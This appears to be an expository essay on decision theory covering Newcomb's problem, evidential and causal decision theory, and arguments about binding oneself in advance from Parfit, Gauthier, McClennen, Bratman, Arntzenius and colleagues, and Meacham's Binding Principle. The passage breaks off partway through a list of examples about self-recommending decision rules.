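# Binding arguments and self-modification arguments in decision theory: Meacham, Spohn and the AI safety community

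## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories, and what it means to bind oneself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, should choose given its beliefs and values. The standard theories handle one choice at a time. In some cases, an agent that follows them at every step foreseeably ends up badly off, and would have been glad to bind itself beforehand to a different course of action. There are several arguments that such an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. The philosopher Christopher Meacham developed a decision theory along these lines in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), which examines how much the ability to commit oneself matters. Another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, reached a related conclusion soon afterwards by different reasoning. People working on AI safety came to the question by asking which decision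 procedure a machine would choose if it could rewrite its own code.

Most of the debate turns on one puzzle, Newcomb's problem, and on two theories that disagree about it.

### Two ways to calculate

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of confidence that the proposition is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, take each way things might turn out, multiply its utility by the agent's credence that things will turn out that way if it performs the act, and add up the results. Meacham writes this as

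EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities w, and cr(w : a) stands for the credence in w given, in some sense, the act a. The standard rule is to perform an act with the highest expected utility.

The dispute is over what "in some sense" means. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why the credences used to evaluate an act must depend on that act. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has fun and 1 if she studies; failing is worth −2 if she has fun and −8 if she studies. Not studying is better for her whether she passes or fails, so she decides not to study. This is bad reasoning, because studying changes her chances of passing. If she has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has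 one of −0.6.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the act's causal influence, so the agent's credence in anything it cannot affect stays the same whichever act it is considering. The two theories agree about the student because studying is both a sign that she will pass and a cause of her passing. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause.

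### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, or both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

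| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the problem through with a predictor whom the agent trusts to be right 99% of the time, whichever choice it makes, and with each dollar worth one unit of utility. Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

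- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, because the expected payoff is far higher. With these payoffs, EDT favors one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Under CDT, by contrast, the agent evaluates both options using the same credence, q, that the million is in the box, because its choice cannot change yesterday's prediction.

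- One box: 1,000,000q
- Both boxes: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Both boxes win by exactly $1,000, and the value of q makes no difference.

That last fact is the basis of the dominance argument for taking both boxes. One option dominates another if it turns out better in every state of the world, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. The student's reasoning had the same form, but it failed because her act influenced which column she would be in, and the choice of boxes has no such influence.

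Schwarz's chapter adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can send the agent a secret signal with her advice. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore already knows what a well-informed friend would advise, and it seems odd to do the opposite. Strangely, a follower of EDT would also pay not to look inside the opaque box. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and a good predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty.

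Nozick defended the dominance argument with a parallel case, which he repeated in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is. David Lewis, who developed one of the main versions of CDT, called this mistake "managing the news".

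The parallel is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. Defenders of EDT can say that the man already learns what he needs to know about his genes from his taste for scholarship, and that he learns nothing more by acting on it. They can't give this reply in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's confidence in the predictor holds for each choice it might make. Nozick warned that a clear case cannot decide an unclear one unless someone also explains why the first is clearer.

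People remain divided. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 supported taking one box and 37 supported taking both. Taking one box is less popular among professional philosophers. About 31% accepted it or leaned towards it in the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The obvious complaint against CDT is that its followers leave with a thousand dollars while one-boxers leave with a million. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) takes its title from this taunt and gives the now-standard reply. The two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose, and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. The riches, Lewis wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". He took the point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued in 1978 that anyone who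 can predict irrational behaviour and pays well for it will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", since the money goes into the box before anyone acts irrationally.

Schwarz's chapter illustrates the reply with two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair pays a thousand pounds if you are dark and a million if you are blonde. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it. A one-boxer will object that the payout in Newcomb's problem depends on how people make decisions, and hair has nothing to do with that.

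Lewis did not think the reply should convert anybody. He tried to construct a predictor who would punish followers of EDT in the same way, by leaving $1 million exactly when she foresees the choice EDT calls irrational, but no such predictor is possible. If the irrational choice is to take one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of the million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same happens if the irrational choice is to take both. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more, which breaks the tie. A follower of EDT therefore has no reason to grant that a predictor can openly reward irrationality, and Lewis called the exchange a standoff.

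Meacham is more critical of the reply: he thinks it shows only that CDT is consistent, which nobody doubted, and leaves the one-boxers' wealth seeming to count in their favour. This seems right as far as it goes, since the reply explains why two-boxers need not be embarrassed but gives one-boxers no reason to start two-boxing.

### Before and after the prediction

So far the agent has arrived after the predictor finished her work. Now suppose that it hears about the arrangement a day earlier, before she has examined the agent, and that it can bind itself, meaning that it can commit irrevocably to taking one box. It would then have no decision left to make the next day.

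Here CDT and EDT agree. If the commitment will influence what the predictor finds, it helps cause the million to be in the box, and CDT counts that effect in full. With the same 99% accuracy, binding oneself to one box is worth $990,000. An agent that stays free, and can foresee that it will take both boxes, expects $11,000. These are the same two figures EDT gave, but here each rests on a causal connection. A follower of CDT would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself. Schwarz's blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* calls it uncontroversial that someone who can make this commitment in time should make it.

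Committing to one box benefits a CDT agent only if the commitment comes early enough to influence the prediction. Meacham describes a version in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. No commitment can influence that forecast, so a CDT agent that bound itself to one box would only be giving away $1,000. In the ordinary version, the advantage disappears when the predictor closes the box. A CDT agent that favoured commitment in the morning but did not manage to commit itself will favour both boxes in the afternoon. Its values and decision rule are the same as before, but it can no longer affect what is in the box.

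Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* had already made this distinction. They said they would take both boxes if the prediction came before they had ever thought about the problem. If it came later, they would try to decide on one box while their decision could still affect the prediction, and a few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

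The appeal of commitment is also separate from that of EDT. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. They argued instead that being committed to one box makes the million likely, and many agreed that this argument would apply even if both boxes were transparent, a version in which EDT favours taking both.

But these students were answering a question about someone who had made no commitment. In the standard problem, the agent learns of the arrangement when the box is already full or empty. It can see that it would have gained a great deal from having been bound beforehand. Meacham, Spohn and the AI safety researchers try to show that the value of this missed commitment bears on what the agent should choose now, or to work out what the drawbacks of accepting this would be.

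### Acts, plans and dispositions

Whether "it would be good to be a one-boxer" implies "it would be good to take one box" depends on what exactly is being judged.

An act is an option open to the agent at a given moment, such as taking only the opaque box. A plan settles in advance what to do at later choices. An agent can judge a plan as a whole by the outcome it would lead to if carried out, but may not follow it, because when the time comes the agent may reconsider and prefer a different option. Binding removes that possibility. Meacham makes the idea precise by treating binding as an extra option that leads directly to the outcome the plan would have led to.

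A disposition is an agent's standing tendency to choose in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. It may come from planning, upbringing, or something the agent never thought about. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor cannot see tomorrow's act, so she studies what the agent is like today and fills the box if she finds a one-boxer. Being disposed to take one box can therefore be worth nearly a million dollars, even though the act of taking one box, with the money already in place, costs a thousand.

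The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* offers this distinction as a way to reconcile the two camps. A rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box. The disposition leads to a favourable prediction and later to taking one box, an act that is still free and still irrational. Someone who failed to prepare and now takes both boxes may have made a mistake earlier, but is choosing rationally in the present circumstances.

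Schwarz describes the committed agent differently. On this description, someone who is truly bound to take one box doesn't decide anything at the boxes and only carries out what an earlier self set up. A perfectly rational follower of CDT can therefore get a million dollars without ever having made an irrational choice. The encyclopedia's agent gets the same money, but acts irrationally by the standards of CDT.

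Both descriptions separate the value of the disposition from the rationality of the act, but others do not. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions an assumption it describes as common there, that it is rational to act in accordance with the dispositions one would wish to have. Anyone who accepts that assumption, and also accepts the calculation that favours committing to one box, has to take one box even if the prediction was made long ago and they never made a commitment.

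## Plans, dispositions and commitment before 2004

By the time Meacham wrote, philosophers had long disagreed about whether an act is rational if it would be good to be disposed to do it. Some came to the question from Newcomb's problem. Others came to it by asking why self-interested people should keep their promises, whether a country could sensibly intend to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or how people resist temptation.

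### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper, whose 1978 paper gave followers of CDT their standard reply to "why ain'cha rich?", also described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. In Meacham's retelling, the predictor and payoffs are the same as in the original, with the possible million in the first box and the $1,000 in the second.

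An agent who can see the contents of the boxes could make the prediction false by taking both boxes when the first is full and only the first when it is empty. Meacham excludes such agents from the game. Another agent would take only the first box if it held the million and both if it was empty, so either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves this agent's first box empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a rival to both CDT and EDT, uses a simpler rule, under which the predictor fills the first box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take only the one with the million. This agent would therefore get the million.

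CDT favors taking both boxes here for the same reason as before. EDT now does too, whether or not the million is there, because the agent can see what is in the boxes and its act is no longer evidence about their contents. If the million is there, the agent is certain of it whichever act it considers, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If the first box is empty, the figures are $0 and $1,000.

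A good predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the first box empty. If she is right 99% of the time, these followers average $11,000. Agents who take one box no matter what they see average $990,000.

Gibbard and Harper concluded from this that the taunt about riches cannot favor EDT over CDT, because it counts equally against both. It also favors a policy of leaving $1,000 behind in plain view, which looked crazy to them. Lewis's proof that no predictor can openly reward what EDT counts as irrational doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent trusts the prediction whichever act it is considering. An agent looking at a million dollars can't trust the prediction while considering taking both boxes, since taking both would mean the prediction was wrong.

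Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents an answer for defenders of EDT through Erica, a one-boxer arguing with a two-boxer called Chloe. Both have played a game with two transparent cups, in which the left cup held $100 or nothing and the right cup held $10. Another contestant, Fred, saw the $100 and took only that. Erica's left cup was empty. Chloe asks why Fred's greater winnings don't show that he chose better. Erica replies that she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices. If she had seen $100, she would have taken both cups and left with $110. But she says it is fair to compare her winnings with Chloe's, because they had the same evidence when they stood before the opaque box.

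This is a good reply about the moment after the agent has looked, but Meacham thinks the taunt gets its force before then. Before looking, a follower of EDT expects to end up richer by taking one box than by taking both, but also expects to take both, so it would gladly bind itself to taking one. *Functional Decision Theory* adds that followers of both CDT and EDT would commit themselves to one box if they had advance notice. A follower of CDT would need that notice before the prediction is made, while a follower of EDT would need it only before seeing the boxes.

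### The hitchhiker

*Functional Decision Theory* treats one-boxing with transparent boxes as exactly equivalent to paying the driver in a story that the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) told in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver, a stranger, stops, and the man offers a large reward for a lift home. He can't pay until he gets there, and he can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's phrase for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

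In the version quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, the traveler is about to die of thirst and the driver is a perfectly selfish expert at reading faces. In Parfit's own version, the traveler is only stranded overnight, but the structure is the same.

Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. For the promise to be believable, the man would have to be a different sort of person, one who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

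Parfit thought that cases like this do not refute the Self-interest Theory, on which the rational act is whatever will be best for oneself. The man's trouble comes from his disposition, and the theory implies that he should change it if he can. It also implies, as Parfit accepted, that a man who has made himself trustworthy acts irrationally when he pays. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

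Parfit argued that acts do not become rational just because they come from motives that it is rational to acquire and keep. His main support is a case he named after Thomas Schelling, the theorist of bargaining and conflict. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, since the family could identify the robber's car and he would have reason to kill them all. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He begs the robber to go on torturing him, and the robber sees that threats are useless and can only flee. Taking the drug was rational. The man's behavior under its influence is irrational, even though it would also be irrational for him to sober up while the robber is in the house.

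The phenomenon also occurs without robbers or mind-reading. Parfit's Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared less about the books, and then the work would bore her. Her motives are the best ones for her to have, but they sometimes lead her to do what is worse for her.

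Perhaps the man in the desert could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping promises is rational. Parfit argued that even this would not make the belief true. If the Self-interest Theory is correct, the belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is wrong, then its support for acquiring the belief is worth nothing. A theory that recommends believing something else is "self-effacing", in Parfit's terms, and might still be the best theory. (Brian Skyrms had raised a related question in 1982, about whether a decision rule would recommend its own adoption.)

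David Gauthier objected that the drugged man's crazy acts are rational on any view, because they help him by convincing the robber that threats won't work. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answered by changing the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. In this version, the man gains nothing by burning his own manuscripts.

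In the revised case, the drug helps the man for reasons unrelated to his acts, whereas the driver in the desert would give the lift only because he expected the payment. The revised case refutes the claim that every act resulting from a useful disposition is rational. It leaves open the narrower claim that acts like paying the driver are rational.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Gauthier defended a claim of this kind for two decades. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for himself, with a constrained maximizer. The constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep them too, even when breaking them would benefit him more.

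The comparison depends on how well people can detect each other's dispositions. Suppose two people who cooperate get 2 each, two who cheat get 1 each, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers, who recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time. The rest always cheat, and fool a constrained maximizer 20% of the time. Constrained maximizers then average 1.3 and cheats average 1.2. If the cheats succeed 30% of the time, they average 1.3 and constrained maximizers average 1.25. Gauthier thought people were "translucent" enough for constrained maximizers to do better.

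From this he inferred that keeping the agreement is itself rational, because an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. In the same 2001 paper, Parfit attacked the inference with a story about two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to blow them both up unless the other obeys. The other escapes this slavery by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, the first demands a coconut on pain of death. Parfit asks whether it is rational to refuse, given that refusing will certainly kill them both.

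Gauthier at first said yes. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition once it has turned out to make their lives go worse. Parfit then changed the story. In the new version, the disposition saved the islander's life some time ago, so it has been worth having overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Refusing the coconut still looks absurd. Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still beneficial. This avoids the absurd verdict about the coconut, but he could then no longer defend keeping many of the promises he wanted to defend. For example, the traveler no longer benefits from being trustworthy once he has reached his front door.

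Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, and that acts which follow from a useful disposition may be unwelcome side effects. That seems right about burning one's manuscripts under the influence of a drug, but it is less convincing about the hitchhiker, because being trustworthy in his case consists in being ready to pay.

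Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's newest work into account. In "Assure and Threaten", published that year, Gauthier moved from dispositions to plans. He proposed that an agent should carry on with a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan, even when some other act would now be better still. Suppose a night in the desert is worth 0, getting home is worth 10, and the reward costs 2. A traveler who pays ends up with 8. Cheating would give him 10, but he should pay because without the plan he would have had 0. By the same test, someone whose threat has failed usually has no reason to carry it out, because doing so would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

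This is an improvement because it gives a principled distinction between promises and suicidal retaliation. But Parfit's revised island story still seems to be a problem for it. If ignoring a threat once saved the islander's life, he may be better off than if he had never adopted the policy, even if he later dies over a coconut.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) approached the problem through sequences of choices. Here is a small example. In the morning a woman decides whether to go to a party that evening. If she goes, she will decide at eleven whether to leave or to stay until three. Her utilities for the outcomes are partly different by then:

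| Outcome | Utility in the morning | Utility at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 |
| Go, and leave at eleven | 6 | 6 |
| Go, and stay until three | 1 | 8 |

If she doesn't consider her later preferences, she goes to the party planning to leave at eleven, changes her mind, and gets the outcome she had ranked worst that morning.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts that at eleven she will prefer staying, which has a value of 8, to leaving, which has a value of 6. She therefore won't carry out a plan to leave early, so her real options in the morning are staying at home, with a value of 4, and a late night, with a value of 1. She stays at home. If a friend offers to bind her by dragging her out at eleven, she accepts, even though the inconvenience lowers the value of the evening by 1, to 5.

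A resolute chooser adopts the plan worth 6 and carries it out without needing a friend's help. McClennen stressed that sophisticated choice can be worse by the standards of both the earlier and the later self. This is true here, because even at eleven the woman values having gone and left early at 6, and an evening at home at only 4.

The hitchhiker faces the same problem even though his values don't change. A sophisticated traveler predicts that he won't pay, can't make a believable promise, and gets 0, while a resolute traveler pays and gets 8.

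Sophisticated choosers accept a principle that McClennen called separability, on which an agent partway through a decision tree should choose as if the tree had started there. Resolute choosers reject it because they think the plan they adopted earlier bears on what they should do now.

Critics find this hard to accept. At eleven the woman still has 8 available and chooses 6. If her resolution has changed her preferences, the 8 in the table is wrong and there is no conflict to resolve. If it hasn't, she is acting against her preferences, and a defender of standard decision theory will call that irrational even if it leaves her better off. Meacham makes a related point about binding. One could think of an agent who can bind herself as having extra willpower instead of extra options, but this willpower doesn't help a follower of standard decision theory. She would carry out a plan that agrees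 with the theory even without extra willpower, and she can't carry out any other plan and still be following the theory.

### Bratman on intentions

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) started from the fact that people settle things in advance because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. Someone who intends to drive to the airport tomorrow stops debating whether to go, works out when to leave, and turns down invitations that would clash with the trip. A desire to go to the airport would not have all these effects, since a desire is only one consideration among others.

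On Bratman's account, an intention normally persists because the person doesn't reopen the question. Whether that is rational depends on how well their general habits of reconsidering serve them over time. This resembles Gauthier's appeal to dispositions, but it gives much less support for sticking to a plan. If the person does reconsider and finds that the reasons now favor something else, the old intention is not a further reason to stick to the plan. Otherwise anyone could create a reason for doing something foolish just by intending to do it.

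On Bratman's account, the hitchhiker who gets home and pays without reconsidering may therefore be rational, but the account gives him little reason to pay if he does reconsider. In a 1998 essay, Bratman suggested that it matters whether the agent would later regret abandoning the plan. The woman at the party would regret staying until three, but the hitchhiker might not regret keeping his money. For the same reason, Bratman rejected Gauthier's view that one should drink the liquid in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the prize is for intending to drink it.

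### What the agent must already have

Meacham refers readers who think that foreseeable disasters count against standard decision theory to Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. Their theories all rely on something in the agent's past or character, so they are of limited help to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already on the table.

McClennen's resolute chooser needs an earlier plan and enough resolve to follow it when another act looks better. The newcomer has no such plan to follow. Bratman's agent needs an earlier intention and a settled habit of not reconsidering such intentions. Gauthier's 1986 theory needs no explicit plan, but it does need the right disposition, and someone who lacks it can't make an act rational by pointing out that the disposition would have been useful. His 1994 theory requires a plan that the agent has actually adopted. Meacham's theory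 is meant to apply also to the newcomer, who has no earlier plan, special willpower or disposition.

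## Is a decision theory to blame when agents who cannot bind themselves do badly?

A defender of standard decision theory can admit that its followers foreseeably do badly in some cases but deny that the theory is at fault, because these agents may suffer only because they cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defended this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004. The paper presents several puzzles about infinity, and the central one involves no predictor, bargaining or change in the agent's values.

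### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute and halves the wait before each later piece, so he offers her all of them within two minutes. Eve loses her place in the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but there is no penalty for taking only finitely many.

In the original version, Eve cares most about staying in the Garden and next about eating as much of the apple as possible. Meacham assigns numbers to these preferences. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and the whole apple 1. Expulsion is worth −10.

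Eve is sure that taking or refusing one piece will have no influence on what she does about the others. When Satan offers her the first piece, she can therefore reason as follows:

- If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose Eden anyway, and the first piece makes her 1/2 better off.
- If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, one more won't bring the penalty, and the first piece again makes her 1/2 better off.

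So she takes it. The same argument applies to the second piece, with a gain of 1/4, and to the nth piece, with a gain of 1/2ⁿ. She takes them all and ends up with

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

Eve would have ended up with 0 if she had refused every piece, and with about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten. She can work this out before the first offer, but knowing it doesn't help her.

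CDT leads to this result directly, but for EDT Meacham has to assume that Eve doesn't treat one choice as evidence about the others. This is a bigger assumption, since someone who repeatedly faces the same argument would normally expect to respond the same way each time. Arntzenius and colleagues, who follow CDT, grant that a follower of EDT could see this as a reason to refuse a piece, but they don't think it is a good reason.

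Eve would have no trouble if she chose all her pieces at once. Adding any given piece improves her selection, whatever else she picks, but it doesn't follow that she must pick every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing clothes for a party. If a pair of green pants improves every possible outfit, then the best outfit includes the green pants. That inference is safe because there are finitely many outfits, so one must be best. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite one by adding a piece, and every infinite one gets her expelled. She can only pick some large finite number of pieces and accept that a larger number would have been slightly better.

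When the offers come one at a time, she can't choose a set of pieces. She might plan to take a million pieces and stop, but she will still be free to take the next one, and taking it will be an improvement. The plan would work if she could bind herself to it.

It would also help if her first choice influenced the later ones strongly enough. If it would cause her to make the same choice about every later piece, she should refuse the first piece. But the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to the authors that the influence would have to be almost perfect. If she refused the first piece but still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

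### Blaming the inability

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself and her choices don't influence each other, rationality requires her to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite number of advisors, who sit in separate cubicles and want only what is best for Eve. Each decides about one piece of the apple. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every other advisor, so Eve loses Eden although none of them has made a mistake.

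One could reply that each choice is rational and only the pattern is irrational. The authors reject this because people only ever face particular decisions, so a rule about whole patterns would never give them a motive. They think that if every choice was rational, there is nothing left to criticize. Hedden (2012) takes a related position in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, arguing that a theory of practical rationality evaluates decisions. He uses this to resist arguments that infer which beliefs and preferences are rational from how rational agents would behave over time.

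On this diagnosis, Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Binding was already well known to help people who expect their values to change, such as Ulysses before he sailed past the Sirens. Eve would benefit from it even though her values stay the same.

Cases like this can arise even with finitely many decisions. In another of the paper's examples, Gretel makes only two bets about where a dart has landed on a board. Her credence that it landed in a certain region R is 1/3. The board also divides into infinitely many other parts, and learning that the dart hit any one of these would raise her credence in R to 2/3. This is possible only because there are infinitely many parts. If there were finitely many, 1/3 would have to be an average of numbers that are all 2/3.

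First, someone offers Gretel a bet in which she loses $3 if the dart is in R and wins $2 if it isn't. She expects to gain 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents, so she accepts. She then learns which part the dart hit and is offered a second bet, in which she wins $2 if the dart is in R and loses $3 if it isn't. With her new credence, she again expects to gain about 33 cents, so she accepts. Together, the two bets cost her $1 wherever the dart is. She can foresee this loss, and if she could bind herself, she would commit at the start to declining the second bet.

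Philosophers often take vulnerability to a sure loss as a sign of irrationality. A standard argument against circular preferences, for example, is that a trader could offer someone who has them a series of attractive exchanges that leaves him poorer. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that arguments from sure losses on bets have no force in infinite cases. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) considers a more general threat. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet a trader could exploit her in the same way as someone with circular preferences. The paper examines whether binding or a different account of deliberation could solve the problem, and concludes that if neither can, this kind of argument from exploitation is invalid.

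### The Binding Principle

Meacham states the idea behind this diagnosis as a general claim, the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues didn't put it this way, but they confirmed to Meacham that this was what they had in mind.

Elga noticed that the principle needs a restriction. A rule might require agents who can bind themselves to maximize expected utility and everyone else to minimize it. Its terrible results would arise only for agents who can't bind themselves, but those results obviously count against the rule. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to rules whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

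The answer also depends on what binding is. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that binding makes followers of standard decision theory better off. Extra willpower wouldn't do that, so binding must consist in having more options.

Meacham defines exactly what it means for an agent to be able to bind itself. A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. A decision tree has a decision problem at each node and a branch for each act. The tree's "binding closure" is the tree with one binding act added to every node for each comprehensive strategy. Performing a binding act takes the agent straight to the outcome it would have reached from that node by following the strategy. An agent can bind itself if and only if it is in a tree of this kind.

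In the party case, the woman's morning node gains an act that leads straight to her going and leaving at eleven. That outcome is worth 6 to her, so she chooses the act. She loses nothing by it, as she would by having the friend drag her out. Eve's first node gains infinitely many acts, including taking the first hundred pieces and no more. Meacham also allows for partial binding, which settles some later choices and leaves the rest open.

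An agent can perform a binding act only at a node, so she cannot bind herself before her first decision. This matters a great deal for CDT.

### Who gets rich

If the Binding Principle is true, it protects EDT from the two cases that critics use to turn the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT.

One of these is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Followers of EDT do badly there only if they can't bind themselves before looking, so by the Binding Principle their poor results don't count against the theory.

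The other comes from Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, who wanted a case in which followers of CDT predictably get richer than followers of EDT. Mary bets on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time, and the bets pay as follows:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

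Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 per game, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she is going to win it. Whichever she hears, EDT favors the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox. Over the ten games in Meacham's version, she can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down.

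A follower of CDT ignores the announcement because it doesn't report anything that could affect the game. He always bets on the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that the bettor has no opinion about which bet he is going to make. If he were sure that he was about to bet on the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox were going to win, and CDT would favor switching.

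Binding helps Mary too, because if she can commit herself before hearing any announcements, she commits to betting on the Yankees and finishes $7 up. So by the Binding Principle, this case doesn't count against EDT either. That is awkward for Arntzenius, because the principle he and his co-authors used to defend standard decision theory rules out his later reply to the one-boxers.

The Binding Principle doesn't protect CDT in the same way, because when the prediction comes before the agent's birth, a follower of CDT usually gets only $1,000 whether or not she can bind herself. So if the principle is true, the "why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against CDT but not against EDT.

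A follower of EDT can also do badly because she never had a chance to bind herself before learning what the boxes contain. Suppose that the boxes are transparent and that she starts life with credences that already reflect what is in them. She takes both boxes and stays poor. Meacham replies that the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" doesn't apply to her, because it has force only against an agent who can expect ahead of time that one choice will leave her richer and then makes the other choice anyway. This agent never expected to get rich by taking one box.

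Defenders of EDT may not need binding to answer these cases. Schwarz discusses a reply by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who, like Erica with her transparent cups, appeals to the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Once Mary has heard that she will win, she can foresee getting $2 from a bet on the Red Sox and $1 from a bet on the Yankees. In this sense, she never makes a foreseeably worse choice.

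Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging decision theories by whether they agree with EDT. He would compare only agents whose circumstances are the same in every relevant respect they can't control, including what is already in the boxes. Two-boxers always do better by that standard, but he admits that he has no neutral argument for the standard itself. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question. If Schwarz is right, the Binding Principle doesn't give EDT much of an advantage here, because the taunt isn't good evidence for any decision theory.

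### Rules that recommend other rules

The Binding Principle also bears on a question Skyrms raised in 1982. Choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can ask what a given rule would recommend for that choice. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, relative to some credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest.

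Not every failure to be self-recommending is a defect. Meacham gives three examples:

- Someone knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. It would be best for her to follow a strategy of always betting on heads, whatever she believes when the time comes.
- Someone who cares about other people's happiness expects to care only about money later. By her present values, it would be best to go on promoting happiness.
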